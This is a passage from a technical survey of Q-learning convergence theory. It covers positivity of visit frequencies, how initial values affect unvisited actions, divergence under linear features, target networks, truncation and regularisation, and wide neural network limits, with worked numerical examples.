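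*On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) replaced the card game with a general theorem about noisy contractions. The theorem requires finite state and action spaces, rewards of bounded variance, and the Robbins–Monro step-size conditions for each pair. It does not separately require every pair to be visited infinitely often, because the step-size conditions already imply this.

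Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, also requires infinitely many updates of every pair. The choice of the next pair may depend on anything that has happened so far, but not on future noise. According to Tsitsiklis, Watkins and Dayan's proof implicitly fixes the step sizes for each pair in advance, which rules out exploration guided by experience and even an ordinary simulated trajectory. Tsitsiklis also allows unbounded rewards with finite variance, and updates that use outdated estimates, which can occur when several processors share the work.

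The proof, a version of which Wu gives, shrinks a bound on the errors in stages. Suppose that from some time on, no error exceeds a bound C. Every target then has an error of at most γC, apart from noise that averages out. Each entry keeps moving towards such targets, so eventually all the errors are below a new bound only slightly larger than γC, and the argument repeats with that bound. If the learner stops updating an entry, its error may stay close to C, and the next stage then can't begin because the new bound has to hold for every entry at once.

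Zhang returns to the step sizes usually used in practice, which depend on time, not on how often the learner has visited the pair. The theorem assumes a fixed policy, an irreducible and aperiodic chain of state-action pairs, and step sizes 1/(t+2)^ν with ν between 2/3 and 1. These assumptions imply positivity. Zhang points out that, with a shared step size, an older-style proof would also have to show that the step sizes applied to each pair sum to infinity. Positivity guarantees this in this setting.

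### One state and two actions

If some μ(x,a) is zero, the corresponding row of the ODE is dq(x,a)/dt = 0, and that entry stays frozen at its initial value. With the frozen entries held constant, the Bellman update of the other entries is still a contraction, so they converge to a unique fixed point, which depends on the frozen values. The rest points of the ODE therefore form a continuum with as many dimensions as there are frozen entries, and the initial table determines which one the learner reaches.

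Take a problem with one state and two actions, L and R, and let γ = 0.5. L pays 1 and R pays 2. The optimal policy always takes R, so Q*(R) = 2/(1−0.5) = 4, and taking L once before switching to R gives Q*(L) = 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The behaviour policy always takes L. The estimate for R stays at its initial value q₀, and the estimate for L follows

dq(L)/dt = 1 + 0.5 max(q(L), q₀) − q(L).

The estimate for L tends to the value at which the equation is at rest. If q₀ ≤ 2, that value is 2, and the maximum there is q(L) itself. If q₀ > 2, the value is 1 + q₀/2, which is less than q₀, so the maximum there is q₀.

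| Initial value of R | Final estimate for L (true value 3) | Final estimate for R (true value 4) | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | L |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | either |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | R |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | R |

The learner has unlimited data on L, but its estimate for L is correct only if q₀ is 4. With q₀ = 10, both estimates are far too high, and the greedy policy is right only by luck.

If R instead gives a reward of −5 and everything else stays the same, the best policy is to always take L, so Q*(L) = 2 and Q*(R) = −5 + 0.5 × 2 = −4. With q₀ = 10, the estimates for L and R again settle at 6 and 10, so the greedy policy always takes R. Its return is −10, compared with 2 for the behaviour policy.

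In both versions the learner receives the same data, with a reward of 1 at every step. Any algorithm that starts the same way in both must therefore recommend the same policy, and that policy won't be optimal in at least one of them. This is the simplest case of Watkins and Dayan's claim that no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy under weaker conditions. The data contain no information about the unvisited pair, so Q-learning leaves its value at whatever number the programmer put in the table.

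In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) state the general result that tabular Q-learning on a fixed set of recorded transitions converges to the optimal values of an altered decision problem. In that problem, each untried pair ends the process and gives its initial estimate as the reward. This reward has the same role as the bottom card in the card game.

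### How the error enters

In the example, the wrong number reaches the estimate for L through the maximum in the target, which is the only possible route when the behaviour policy is fixed and the data come from a single long trajectory. Suppose (x,a) has positive frequency and sometimes leads to y. Then μ(y) is at least μ(x,a)P(y|x,a), which is positive, so y is recurrent, meaning the chain keeps returning to it. If an action u has zero frequency in y, then b(u|y) must be zero, so the learner has never tried u there and q(y,u) still has its initial value.

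So states that drop out of the data do not directly affect the recurrent ones. In the two-state example with p = 0, the learner stays in A, and both entries for B may be badly wrong. But the target for (A,stay) uses only the two entries for A, including the initial value of (A,move). If that value is a positive number c, the estimate for (A,stay) tends to 0.9c, which equals the true value of 8.1 only when c = 9.

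The damage also has a limit. Let Δ be the largest error in the initial value of any untried action at a recurrent state, and let e be the largest error that remains among the recurrent pairs in the long run. Each of these pairs has an error of at most γ times the largest error at its possible next states, so e ≤ γ max(e, Δ). Since γ is below 1, it follows that

e ≤ γΔ.

In the first version of the L/R problem with q₀ = 10, Δ is 6 and the final error for L is 3, which equals the bound. If it takes at least k steps to get from a pair to a state with an untried action, the error at that pair is at most γᵏΔ. For γ = 0.9 and k = 22, that is less than a tenth of Δ.

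An inventory-control experiment by Wang fits this pattern, although it used a kernel instead of a table. The behaviour policy reached only one corner of the state space. The estimates remained accurate there but became unreliable in regions the policy could not reach.

Learning the value of the behaviour policy itself avoids the problem. An on-policy target has the average

Σ_u b(u|y) q(y,u)

in place of the maximum, so an action that b never takes has a weight of zero. In the L/R problem the estimate for L then tends to 2, whatever q₀ is, and 2 is the correct value of always taking L. Jaakkola and colleagues note that temporal-difference prediction, which estimates the value of a single policy, gives the same answers as Q-learning in a problem with one action per state. In such a problem the maximum has nothing to choose from.

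Zhang's theorem for prediction with linear features assumes that the chain of *states* is irreducible and aperiodic, while the theorem for Q-learning assumes this of the chain of state-action *pairs*. The behaviour policy "always L" satisfies the condition for prediction but not the one for Q-learning. Knowing the correct value of always taking L does not help anyone decide whether to switch to R.

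### Whether positivity is necessary

Positivity is sufficient for convergence, given the other premises, but it is not necessary. Suppose that a learner with one state takes L once, R twice, L four times, R eight times, and so on, doubling each time. The share of L in the data keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, so the distribution μ in the assumption does not exist. Yet the learner tries both actions infinitely often. Even with the shared step size 1/t, each long block adds about 0.69 to the sum of that action's step sizes, so both sums are infinite and Tsitsiklis's theorem applies. Tsitsiklis avoided the ODE method because it would have required well-defined average frequencies. If a learner tries an action with probability 1/t, the action's long-run frequency is zero, but the learner can still converge if each pair has its own step sizes.

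If rewards or transitions are random, learning Q* exactly requires infinitely many visits to each pair. A finite number of visits gives only an estimate of the average rewards and transition probabilities, and two problems with slightly different values could have produced the same observations. In a deterministic problem, one visit to each pair reveals every reward and next state, and a planner could then compute Q* exactly. Q-learning in its usual form still needs repeated visits, because each update with a step size below 1 keeps part of the old estimate.

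For a particular problem and initial table, the learner may not need to try every action. The estimates at all the recurrent pairs converge to their true values if, at every recurrent state, the behaviour policy sometimes takes an optimal action and no untried action has an initial estimate above the true value of the best action. The maximum then has the correct value even though the untried actions are never updated. For example, when R pays −5 and q₀ = 0, the estimate for L tends to its true value of 2. The estimate for R is wrong by 4, but this does no harm because the greedy policy still doesn't take R. However, checking these conditions requires knowing which actions are optimal.

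Under positivity, the table converges to Q* whatever its initial values. Those values have a lasting effect only where visits run out, and for untried actions it matters whether they are too high or too low. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no true value is below 0, so a table that starts at 0 never overestimates a recurrent pair in the long run. The limit is the best value that the learner could achieve using only the actions it has tried. Cautious methods reach the same limit from any starting table by leaving untried actions out of the maximum, as *$\beta$-DQN* (2025) proves for one such rule. However, these methods miss better actions that are untried, like R in the first version of the example.

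At the other extreme, every entry can start at 1/(1−γ). No true value can exceed this, so the table never underestimates in the long run. In the two-state example with p = 0, every entry starts at 10. The estimate for (A,stay) then tends to 9 instead of 8.1, and (A,move) stays at 10. Both are too high, but the greedy policy would correctly move to B.

The danger of an overestimate depends on whether the learner can try the overestimated action. Suppose that in the second version of the L/R problem, with estimates of 6 for L and 10 for R, the learner starts acting greedily and keeps updating with α = 0.5. It takes R, receives −5, and computes the target −5 + 0.5 × 10 = 0. The estimate for R falls from 10 to 5, so L is now the greedy action. As Fujimoto and colleagues point out, a learner that can collect new data will test its overestimates and correct them, while a learner with a fixed dataset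 cannot. Acting greedily does not correct underestimates in the same way. If both estimates start at 0, R gives a reward of 2, and the greedy learner takes L first, the estimate for L rises above 0 and the learner never tries R.

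## Linear function approximation: what positivity contributes and where it falls short

When Q-values are stored in a table, positivity ensures that every entry keeps being updated until it reaches its true value. With linear features, state-action pairs share parameters, which have no visit frequencies of their own, so proofs instead require the feature covariance matrix Σ to be positive definite. This is enough for convergence if the learner evaluates the policy that collects its data. But Q-learning evaluates the greedy policy, and its estimates can grow without limit even when every pair is visited equally often.

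### What the data can determine

Write E_μ for an average over state-action pairs weighted by μ. With linear features, the mean ODE is at rest where

E_μ[φ(x,a)((TQ_θ)(x,a) − φ(x,a)ᵀθ)] = 0,

which rearranges to

Σθ = E_μ[φ(x,a)(TQ_θ)(x,a)].

If Σ is positive definite, it has an inverse, and this condition is equivalent to the projected Bellman equation

Q_θ = ΠTQ_θ.

The projection Π replaces a function of state-action pairs with the linear combination of features that fits it best, weighting each pair's squared error by μ(x,a). In the tabular case, if positivity holds, Π leaves every function unchanged, so the equation becomes Q = TQ.

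Positivity and linearly independent features together make Σ positive definite, but Σ can also be positive definite when the data cover only some of the pairs. In a problem with a million pairs and 20 features, data on 20 pairs are enough if their feature vectors are linearly independent. Suppose three pairs have the feature vectors (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Data on the first two pairs determine both parameters. The estimate for the third pair is then the sum of the other two estimates, whether or not that sum is the pair's true value.

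If Σ is not positive definite, some nonzero vector v satisfies φ(x,a)ᵀv = 0 at every pair with positive frequency. Each update adds a multiple of φ(x,a) to θ, which changes vᵀθ by a multiple of φ(x,a)ᵀv = 0, so the parameters never move in the direction v.

For example, let the data contain only the third pair, which always has reward 2, and let γ = 0. Parameters that start at (0,0) converge to (1,1), while parameters that start at (4,0) converge to (3,−1). Both fit the data perfectly, but the pair with features (1,0) has value 1 under the first and 3 under the second. When γ is positive, these arbitrary values can enter the targets of visited pairs through the maximum, as they do in a table.

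### Learning the value of the behaviour policy

Suppose that the learner only wants the Q-function of the behaviour policy b. Its target then uses the action u that b takes in the next state y, and the mean ODE is linear:

dθ/dt = Aθ + c, where A = E_μ[φ(x,a)(γφ(y,u) − φ(x,a))ᵀ]

and c is the average of φ(x,a) times the reward. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy analysed this case in the 1990s, and Melo and colleagues reproduce the central step of their argument. For any vector v,

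vᵀAv = γE_μ[(φ(x,a)ᵀv)(φ(y,u)ᵀv)] − vᵀΣv.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of the product is at most

√(E_μ[(φ(x,a)ᵀv)²] · E_μ[(φ(y,u)ᵀv)²]).

The first factor under the root is vᵀΣv. The second is also vᵀΣv, because μ is stationary: if the current pair has distribution μ, so does the next pair. Therefore

vᵀAv ≤ −(1−γ)vᵀΣv.

When Σ is positive definite, the right-hand side is negative for every nonzero v. The distance between any two solutions of the ODE then shrinks at a rate of at least (1−γ) times the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, so all solutions converge to the same point. The proof does not require every state-action pair to have positive frequency.

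It requires the current and next state-action pairs to have the same distribution. Off-policy, their distributions generally differ, and the next features can be larger on average than the current ones, so the term with γ may outweigh vᵀΣv.

### Two states and one parameter

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also gave a small example of this failure, which *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (Carvalho, Santos and Melo, 2023) uses as a test case. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. There is one action, and every reward is zero. The single feature equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so the estimates are θ and 2θ. The true values are zero, which θ = 0 represents exactly.

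Let d₁ and d₂ be the shares of the two states in the data. An update in state 1 has the temporal difference 2γθ − θ, and an update in state 2 has 2γθ − 2θ. Multiplying each by its feature and its share gives the average update

θ[d₁(2γ−1) − 4d₂(1−γ)].

At γ = 0.9 the average update is θ(0.8d₁ − 0.4d₂), which pushes θ away from zero whenever d₁ exceeds 1/3. If d₁ = d₂ = 1/2, the average update is 0.2θ. With a step size of 0.01, θ then grows by 0.2 per cent per step on average, so its expected value doubles about every 350 steps.

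Both states have positive frequency here, and Σ = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5, so it is positive definite. But the next state is always state 2, so the average squared feature at the next step is 4. The average product of current and next features is 3. Multiplying this by γ gives 2.7, which exceeds 2.5 by the 0.2 in the update.

A real trajectory leaves state 1 after at most one step and never returns. The long-run distribution therefore violates positivity, with d₁ = 0, but the average update is −0.4θ and the estimate converges to the correct value. To get equal shares, the learner would have to draw states independently or keep resetting the process to state 1 without counting the resets as transitions.

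### How far positivity goes in Q-learning

When Q-learning uses a single long trajectory, the next state still has the same distribution as the current one. The mismatch comes from the action, because the data contain actions chosen by b while the target uses the greedy action. Positivity limits this mismatch. If b takes every action with probability at least b_min in every state, then for any vector v,

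E_μ[max_u (φ(x,u)ᵀv)²] ≤ vᵀΣv / b_min,

since the action that attains the maximum makes up at least a fraction b_min of the visits to its state.

Now compare two parameter vectors whose difference is v. Their targets at a next state y differ by at most γ max_u |φ(y,u)ᵀv|. Averaging the squares over the data and applying the bound gives at most γ²vᵀΣv/b_min, and the projection Π cannot increase a μ-weighted squared error. The operator ΠT therefore multiplies μ-weighted distances by at most γ/√b_min. If

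γ² < b_min,

it is a contraction, the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and the mean ODE converges to it. With K equally likely actions, this covers discount factors below 1/√K, which is about 0.71 for two actions and 0.32 for ten. Most applications use values much closer to 1.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, work with the more general condition

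γ² E_μ[max_u (φ(x,u)ᵀθ)²] < E_μ[(φ(x,a)ᵀθ)²] for every nonzero θ.

Under this condition, they prove that the expected squared error after k updates falls roughly like (log k)/k, given suitable step sizes. In the tabular case, taking a θ that is nonzero at only one pair reduces the condition to γ² < b(a|x), so no behaviour policy satisfies it once γ² reaches 1/K. Since tabular Q-learning converges for every γ below 1, the condition is far from necessary. They also tested Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample, which has 7 states, 2 actions and 14 linearly independent features. When the learner chose both actions equally often, the parameters converged at γ = 0.7 and 0.9 but diverged at 0.97.

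With a single feature, the condition can hold for every γ below 1 if the behaviour policy always takes the action whose feature is largest in absolute value. This policy violates positivity because it never tries the other actions, but the greedy features cannot be larger in absolute value than those in the data.

### The Melo–Meyn–Ribeiro theorem and its correction

Melo and colleagues compare the data with each possible greedy policy separately. Let u_θ(x) be an action that is greedy in state x under the parameters θ, and define

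Σ*(θ) = E_μ[φ(x,u_θ(x))φ(x,u_θ(x))ᵀ].

States in this average have the frequencies that b produces, but the actions are greedy. For matrices, M ≥ N means that vᵀMv ≥ vᵀNv for every v. The corrected version of their 2008 paper requires some η > 0 such that

Σ ≥ 2(1+η)γ²Σ*(θ) for all θ.

The theorem also assumes a fixed behaviour policy that tries every action, a uniformly ergodic chain, bounded features that are linearly independent under μ, and Robbins–Monro step sizes. Under these conditions, Q-learning converges with probability one to a solution of the projected Bellman equation.

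The proof follows two solutions θ₁ and θ₂ of the mean ODE and shows that their difference v = θ₁ − θ₂ shrinks. At a next state y, let u₁ and u₂ be the greedy actions under θ₁ and θ₂. The difference between the two maxima lies between φ(y,u₂)ᵀv and φ(y,u₁)ᵀv. The proof uses the upper bound where φ(x,a)ᵀv is positive and the lower bound elsewhere. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to both parts and combining them bounds the average product of φ(x,a)ᵀv and the difference between the maxima by

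√(vᵀΣv · (vᵀΣ*(θ₁)v + vᵀΣ*(θ₂)v)).

The sum in brackets contains two greedy policies and can be twice as large as either term, which is where the factor of 2 in the condition comes from. Substituting the condition gives

d‖v‖²/dt ≤ −2(1 − 1/√(1+η)) vᵀΣv.

The two solutions therefore approach each other exponentially fast, and the ODE has a single rest point that attracts every solution.

The 2008 version lacked the factor of 2. Lee and He quote its condition, which in the present notation requires Σ − γ²Σ*(θ) to be positive definite for every θ. This weaker condition is enough when there is a single parameter. The graph of the average update against θ is then two straight lines that meet at θ = 0, and both slope downwards because each involves only one greedy policy. With more parameters, two solutions can have different greedy policies, and the corrected proof needs the extra factor.

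Melo and colleagues call even the corrected condition quite restrictive and expect it to hold rarely in practice. In their example, the features have the same norm for all actions. The trace of Σ, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the average squared norm of the features in the data, so replacing b's action with the greedy one leaves the trace unchanged, and Σ and Σ*(θ) have equal traces. Taking traces of both sides of the condition gives 1 ≥ 2(1+η)γ², so γ must be below 1/√2, or about 0.71. The same calculation with the condition as first printed gives only γ < 1, which is no restriction.

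The requirement is even stricter for tabular features, which have norm 1 at every state-action pair. Any action can be greedy for some θ, so the condition becomes b(a|x) ≥ 2(1+η)γ² at every pair. With two equally likely actions, γ must be below 0.5.

Discount factors near 1 are possible if the greedy policies differ enough. Suppose half the data come from states where the two actions have features 0 and 1, and half from states where they have features 0 and −1. If b takes the action with the nonzero feature 90 per cent of the time, then Σ = 0.9. The greedy action has a nonzero feature only in the first group of states when θ is positive and only in the second when θ is negative, so Σ*(θ) = 0.5 in both cases. The condition holds for every γ below about 0.95.

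Q-learning can also converge where both versions of the condition fail. Lee and He give an example with two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and a single feature. For the first action, the feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. For the second, it is 0 and 1. Σ is 1.65, while γ²Σ*(θ) is 2.025 for positive θ. The pair with the largest feature leads to state 1, where the greedy feature is 1, which keeps the average product of current and next features down to 1.05. The slope of the average update for positive θ is therefore 0.9 × 1.05 − 1.65 = −0.705. Lee and He's sufficient condition for non-negative orthogonal features covers this example. If positivity holds, it also covers the bin features described earlier, for any γ below 1.

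### Equations with one, two or no solutions

When these conditions do not hold, the projected Bellman equation may have no solution. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, give an example with a single parameter. The state is a real number that follows x′ = 0.5x + noise regardless of the action taken, and the noise is standard Gaussian. The behaviour policy takes actions 0 and 1 with probability 1/2 each. Exploration is nearly ideal, because every interval of states has positive long-run probability and both actions occur equally often.

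The learner minimises costs, so the target uses a minimum instead of a maximum. The cost is x² for action 0 and x² + w for action 1. The estimate is θψ(x,u), where the feature ψ(x,1) is the logistic function eˣ/(1+eˣ) and ψ(x,0) is a constant r plus the logistic function evaluated at m − x. Mehta and Meyn set γ = 0.9 and vary r, m and w.

| r | m | w | Solutions | Path of the mean ODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
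| 0.1 | −10 | 1 | One | Converges from every start |
| 1 | −1 | 10 | One positive, one negative | Converges to the positive solution from above the negative one, and diverges from below it |
| 1 | −1 | −10 | None | Diverges from every start |

For positive θ, the action with the lower estimated cost is the one with the smaller feature, and for negative θ it is the one with the larger feature. The average update is therefore a straight line on each side of zero, with a different slope on each side. At zero, both lines equal the average product of the feature and the cost.

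To the right of zero the slope is always negative, because the smaller features cannot exceed those in the data on average. To the left it can be positive. With r = 1 and m = −1, action 0 has a feature between 1 and 2 and action 1 has one between 0 and 1, so the target always uses the larger feature, while half the data have the smaller one. When the left slope is positive and the average update at zero is also positive, each line crosses zero once. If the update at zero is negative instead, the average update is negative everywhere and θ tends to minus infinity. The proposition in the paper swaps the signs for these two outcomes, but the paper's formulas and plots agree with the table. Mehta and Meyn find that a behaviour policy that follows the estimates removes the divergence in all three cases.

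A finite example makes the lack of a solution easy to check by hand. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022), in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, consider two states and two actions, where action 1 always leads to state 1 and action 2 always leads to state 2. In state 1 the actions pay 1 and 2, and in state 2 they pay 2 and 4. The single feature of each pair equals its reward. If the learner chooses both actions equally often, each pair makes up exactly a quarter of the data, and the projected Bellman equation is

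θ = 1 + 1.2γθ for θ ≥ 0,
θ = 1 + 0.6γθ for θ < 0.

When γ exceeds 5/6, the first equation holds only for negative θ and the second only for positive θ, so there is no solution. Q-learning diverges although μ is as even as possible.

If the learner in this example always takes action 2 instead, in the long run it visits only one of the four pairs, action 2 in state 2. The equation for positive θ is now θ = 1 + γθ, and at γ = 0.9 the parameter converges to 10. This gives the visited pair its correct value of 40. The other three estimates are far too low, but the greedy policy takes action 2 in both states, which is optimal. But the learner could not have known in advance which action to concentrate on.

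### Target networks and truncation

One way to stabilise Q-learning is to compute its targets with a target network, a copy of the parameters that the learner refreshes only once every K updates. DeepMind used one in its Atari system. Between refreshes the targets are fixed, so the learner solves an ordinary regression problem, which converges if Σ is positive definite. With a large enough K and small steps, each round of K updates approximately replaces Q with ΠTQ.

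If there are as many linearly independent features as pairs, Π changes nothing and each round multiplies the worst error by at most γ. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri prove convergence in this case, which includes Baird's counterexample. With fewer features, T still shrinks the largest error over all pairs, but Π only keeps the μ-weighted squared error from growing, and applying both can increase both kinds of error. In the example with four equally frequent pairs, each round at γ = 0.9 replaces a positive θ with 1 + 1.08θ, so the target network diverges too.

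Chen, Clarke and Maguluri therefore add truncation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no true value exceeds 1/(1−γ), and the algorithm clips the target network's estimates to between −1/(1−γ) and 1/(1−γ) before using them. Dividing all four rewards in the example by 4 puts them in this range, and the clipping limits are then −10 and 10. With the features unchanged and a start at zero, θ grows until the clipping takes effect and then settles at about 3.07.

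| Pair | Estimate after clipping | True value |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, action 1 | 3.07 | 8.8 |
| State 1, action 2 | 6.15 | 9.5 |
| State 2, action 1 | 6.15 | 9.05 |
| State 2, action 2 | 10 | 10 |

The greedy policy is optimal, although three of the estimates are poor. The general theorem bounds the expected worst error by an approximation error divided by 1−γ, plus terms that the learner can make small with more data and smaller steps. This does not prove that the estimates converge. The truncated version of the projected Bellman equation always has a solution, but Chen, Clarke and Maguluri do not establish whether it is unique.

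Their theorem still requires exploration. The behaviour policy must give every action positive probability, and the chain of states must be irreducible and aperiodic. Together, these conditions imply positivity. The step size must also be at most λ_min(1−γ)²/130, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which for a table is μ_min. In the two-state example with states A and B, where μ_min = 1/102 and γ = 0.9, the largest permitted step is less than one millionth.

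### Regularisation and multi-step targets

Regularisation stabilises the parameters by pulling them towards zero. A ridge penalty of strength η subtracts ηθ from the average update, so in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example with equal shares, any η above 0.2 stops the divergence. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, combine ridge regularisation with a target network and prove that linear Q-learning then converges, even if the behaviour policy changes over time.

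The limit is a solution of a different equation. According to Chen, Clarke and Maguluri, for a table it satisfies

Q(x,a) = [μ(x,a)/(μ(x,a)+η)] (TQ)(x,a),

so rare pairs lose the most value. Take the states A and B again, with p = 0.01, q = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and let η = 0.01. The factor is 0.99 for (A,stay) but only 0.495 for the other three pairs. The estimate for (B,stay) settles at about 0.89 instead of 10, although unregularised Q-learning would have found the correct value. The penalty also moves parameter directions that the data never reach, so a singular Σ no longer leaves them at their starting values. It sends them towards zero, which is a default and not something the learner has found out.

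Chen, Clarke and Maguluri raise a similar objection to coupled Q-learning, a 2020 method that updates two sets of parameters at different speeds. For a table of n equally frequent state-action pairs, its limit solves a problem with discount factor γ/n instead of γ. They also mention Greedy-GQ, a 2010 method that uses gradient descent to reduce the gap between Q_θ and ΠTQ_θ. Greedy-GQ is stable without a restrictive condition on the behaviour policy, but its objective is not convex, so it may stop at a point that is not guaranteed to be close to Q*.

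Multi-step targets leave the original problem unchanged. Carvalho and colleagues apply the Bellman operator n times before projecting. Tⁿ has the same fixed point Q* as T, but it shrinks the worst error by a factor of γⁿ. Switching from the worst error to the μ-weighted error multiplies this factor by a constant, but the product is still below 1 when n is large enough. ΠTⁿ is then a contraction with a unique fixed point, which approaches the best μ-weighted fit to Q* as n grows.

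The theorem assumes that Σ is invertible, that the learner draws pairs independently from μ, and that μ_min is positive. The constant contains 1/μ_min, so the size of μ_min affects how many steps the guarantee requires. At γ = 0.9, making μ_min a hundred times smaller adds about 44 steps if nothing else changes.

In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example with equal shares, the guarantee requires n = 12. The average update is θ(3γⁿ − 2.5), which already points towards zero at n = 2, but is only −0.07θ. At n = 4 it is −0.53θ, and Carvalho and colleagues report that their experiment needed n = 4 to converge.

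Applying Tⁿ takes more computation and requires a simulator, because the learner has to try every action at every step of the lookahead. With two actions and n = 12, there are 4,096 action sequences for each target. When transitions are random, simulating each action only once makes the target too high on average, because the maximum tends to pick out lucky outcomes. Applying Tⁿ accurately then requires averaging over many simulations or using a model of the transition probabilities.

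## Wide neural networks: the limit theorem and its positivity condition

With only a few linear features, the projected Bellman equation may have no solution even when the data include every state-action pair. A wide enough neural network avoids this problem because it can fit any table of values on a finite set of pairs. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos proved that, as a network with one hidden layer widens, its Q-learning estimates approach the solution of a differential equation. If every pair has positive long-run frequency, the equation's only rest point is Q*. Their proof that the estimates converge to Q* requires a small discount factor.

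### From single updates to a differential equation

The vector z encodes a state-action pair, and a network with N hidden units gives the estimate (1/√N) Σᵢ Cᵢ σ(Wᵢ·z). The problem has finitely many states and K actions, and the learner chooses actions uniformly at random. The step size is α/N throughout training. The initial weights are random with mean zero and are independent across units.

A single update changes each weight by an amount of order N^(−3/2), because the gradient contributes a factor 1/√N and the step size a factor 1/N. Together, the changes to the N units move the output by order 1/N. After N updates, the output has changed by an amount of order 1, while each weight has moved by only about 1/√N, or about a thousandth in a network with a million units. In the limit, the distribution of the weights therefore stays the same as at the start, and only the outputs change.

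Suppose the learner updates at a pair z′ with temporal difference δ. To leading order, the output at another pair z changes by A(z,z′)δ/N, where

A(z,z′) = α E[σ(W·z)σ(W·z′) + C²σ′(W·z)σ′(W·z′)(z·z′)].

E averages over the initial weights (C,W) of one unit, and σ′ is the derivative of σ. The first term comes from changes in the outer weights and the second from changes in the inner weights. The matrix A therefore measures how much a correction at one pair carries over to each of the others. Apart from the factor α, it is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018 to study the training of wide networks.

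Now let time t be the number of updates divided by N. When N is large, the visit frequencies settle near μ before the outputs have moved much, so the averaging argument behind the mean ODE for tables applies again and gives

dh/dt = A D(Th − h),

where h lists the outputs at all pairs and D is the diagonal matrix of the frequencies μ(x,a). With a table, A is a multiple of the identity, which gives the mean ODE from before. With linear features, the entries of A are the products φ(x,a)ᵀφ(y,u).

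Sirignano and Spiliopoulos call this a random ODE because it starts from random outputs, which are Gaussian with mean zero in the limit. These starting values determine the rest of the path. By their theorem, the network's outputs converge in distribution to this path over any fixed time interval.

### Where positivity enters

At a rest point, A D(Th − h) = 0. If A is positive definite, it has an inverse, so

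D(Th − h) = 0.

Positivity also makes D invertible, so Th = h, and the only solution is Q*. The first step depends on the network and the second on the data.

To see why A is positive definite, take any vector v with one entry per pair. The inner weights contribute a non-negative amount to vᵀAv, so

vᵀAv ≥ α E[(Σ_z v(z)σ(W·z))²].

The right-hand side is zero only if the sum inside the brackets is zero for every W. For functions such as tanh or the sigmoid, this cannot happen with a nonzero v if no pair's vector is a multiple of another's. This condition is needed because a tanh network of this form always gives −z the negative of its estimate at z, so it cannot learn the two values separately. Lam, Sirignano and Wang (2026), in *Weak Convergence Analysis of Online Neural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, use the same kernel and note that appending a constant 1 to every state vector gives each unit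 a bias term. The constant also prevents two different pairs from being multiples of each other.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos assume uniformly random actions "without loss of generality", since any fixed policy that satisfies positivity would also work. The derivation of the ODE requires only that the visit frequencies converge to limits that do not depend on the starting state, and some of those limits may be zero. Positivity matters only for the rest point and for convergence to it.

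### Convergence for small discount factors

A unique rest point may still fail to attract the solutions. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos prove that h converges to Q* from every start if

γ < 2/(1+K).

Their proof follows the error e = h − Q* through the quantity Y = ½eᵀA⁻¹e, which is positive unless e is zero. Let g(x,a) be the expected difference between max h and max Q* at the next state. When we differentiate Y, the matrix A⁻¹ cancels A, and

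dY/dt = −E_μ[e²] + γE_μ[eg].

The size of g is at most the expected largest error at the next state. Each action makes up a fraction 1/K of the visits to a state, so E_μ[g²] ≤ K E_μ[e²]. The inequality 2eg ≤ e² + g² then gives

dY/dt ≤ −(1 − γ(1+K)/2) E_μ[e²],

which is negative under the stated condition. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality does slightly better. It bounds E_μ[eg] by √K E_μ[e²], so convergence holds for every γ below 1/√K. For uniform exploration this is the condition γ² < b_min from the linear case.

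| Actions K | 2/(1+K) | Effective horizon at that γ | 1/√K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 steps | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.7 steps | 0.50 |
| 18 | 0.105 | 1.1 steps | 0.24 |

The Atari games have up to 18 joystick actions. At γ = 0.105, a reward one step later counts for about a tenth as much as an immediate one, so the theorem covers only learners that give little weight to future rewards.

Positivity also affects the speed of convergence. Since E_μ[e²] is at least μ_min times the sum of the squared errors, Y shrinks at a rate proportional to μ_min and to the smallest eigenvalue of A. If the behaviour policy is not uniform, 1/b_min replaces K in the bound. With two actions taken with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 2/11, or about 0.18.

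The proof for tables covers every γ below 1, but it relies on A being diagonal. Each table entry changes only in response to its own Bellman error, so the largest error always shrinks. In a network, updates at other pairs also change a pair's value. For example, suppose two pairs have frequencies 0.1 and 0.9 and errors 1 and −0.5, A has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, and γ = 0. Updates at the first pair reduce its error at rate 0.1, but updates at the second increase it at rate 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405. The largest error therefore grows at first, although Y falls and both errors eventually vanish. Proofs based on Y have a different problem when γ is positive. T always shrinks the largest error, but it may increase the μ-weighted squared error.

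The older argument survives if A is close enough to diagonal. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, prove that small updates shrink the largest error if, for every pair z,

(1+γ) Σ_(z′≠z) |A(z,z′)|μ(z′) ≤ (1−γ)A(z,z)μ(z).

At γ = 0.99, the combined influence of all other pairs on a given pair can be at most half a per cent of that pair's influence on itself. The condition also requires μ to be positive everywhere, unless updates have no effect. Achiam and colleagues themselves call it extremely restrictive. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (2025) proves convergence for tables and linear features from a single assumption, diagonal dominance, but notes that the limit may still give a suboptimal policy.

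### A wide network that diverges

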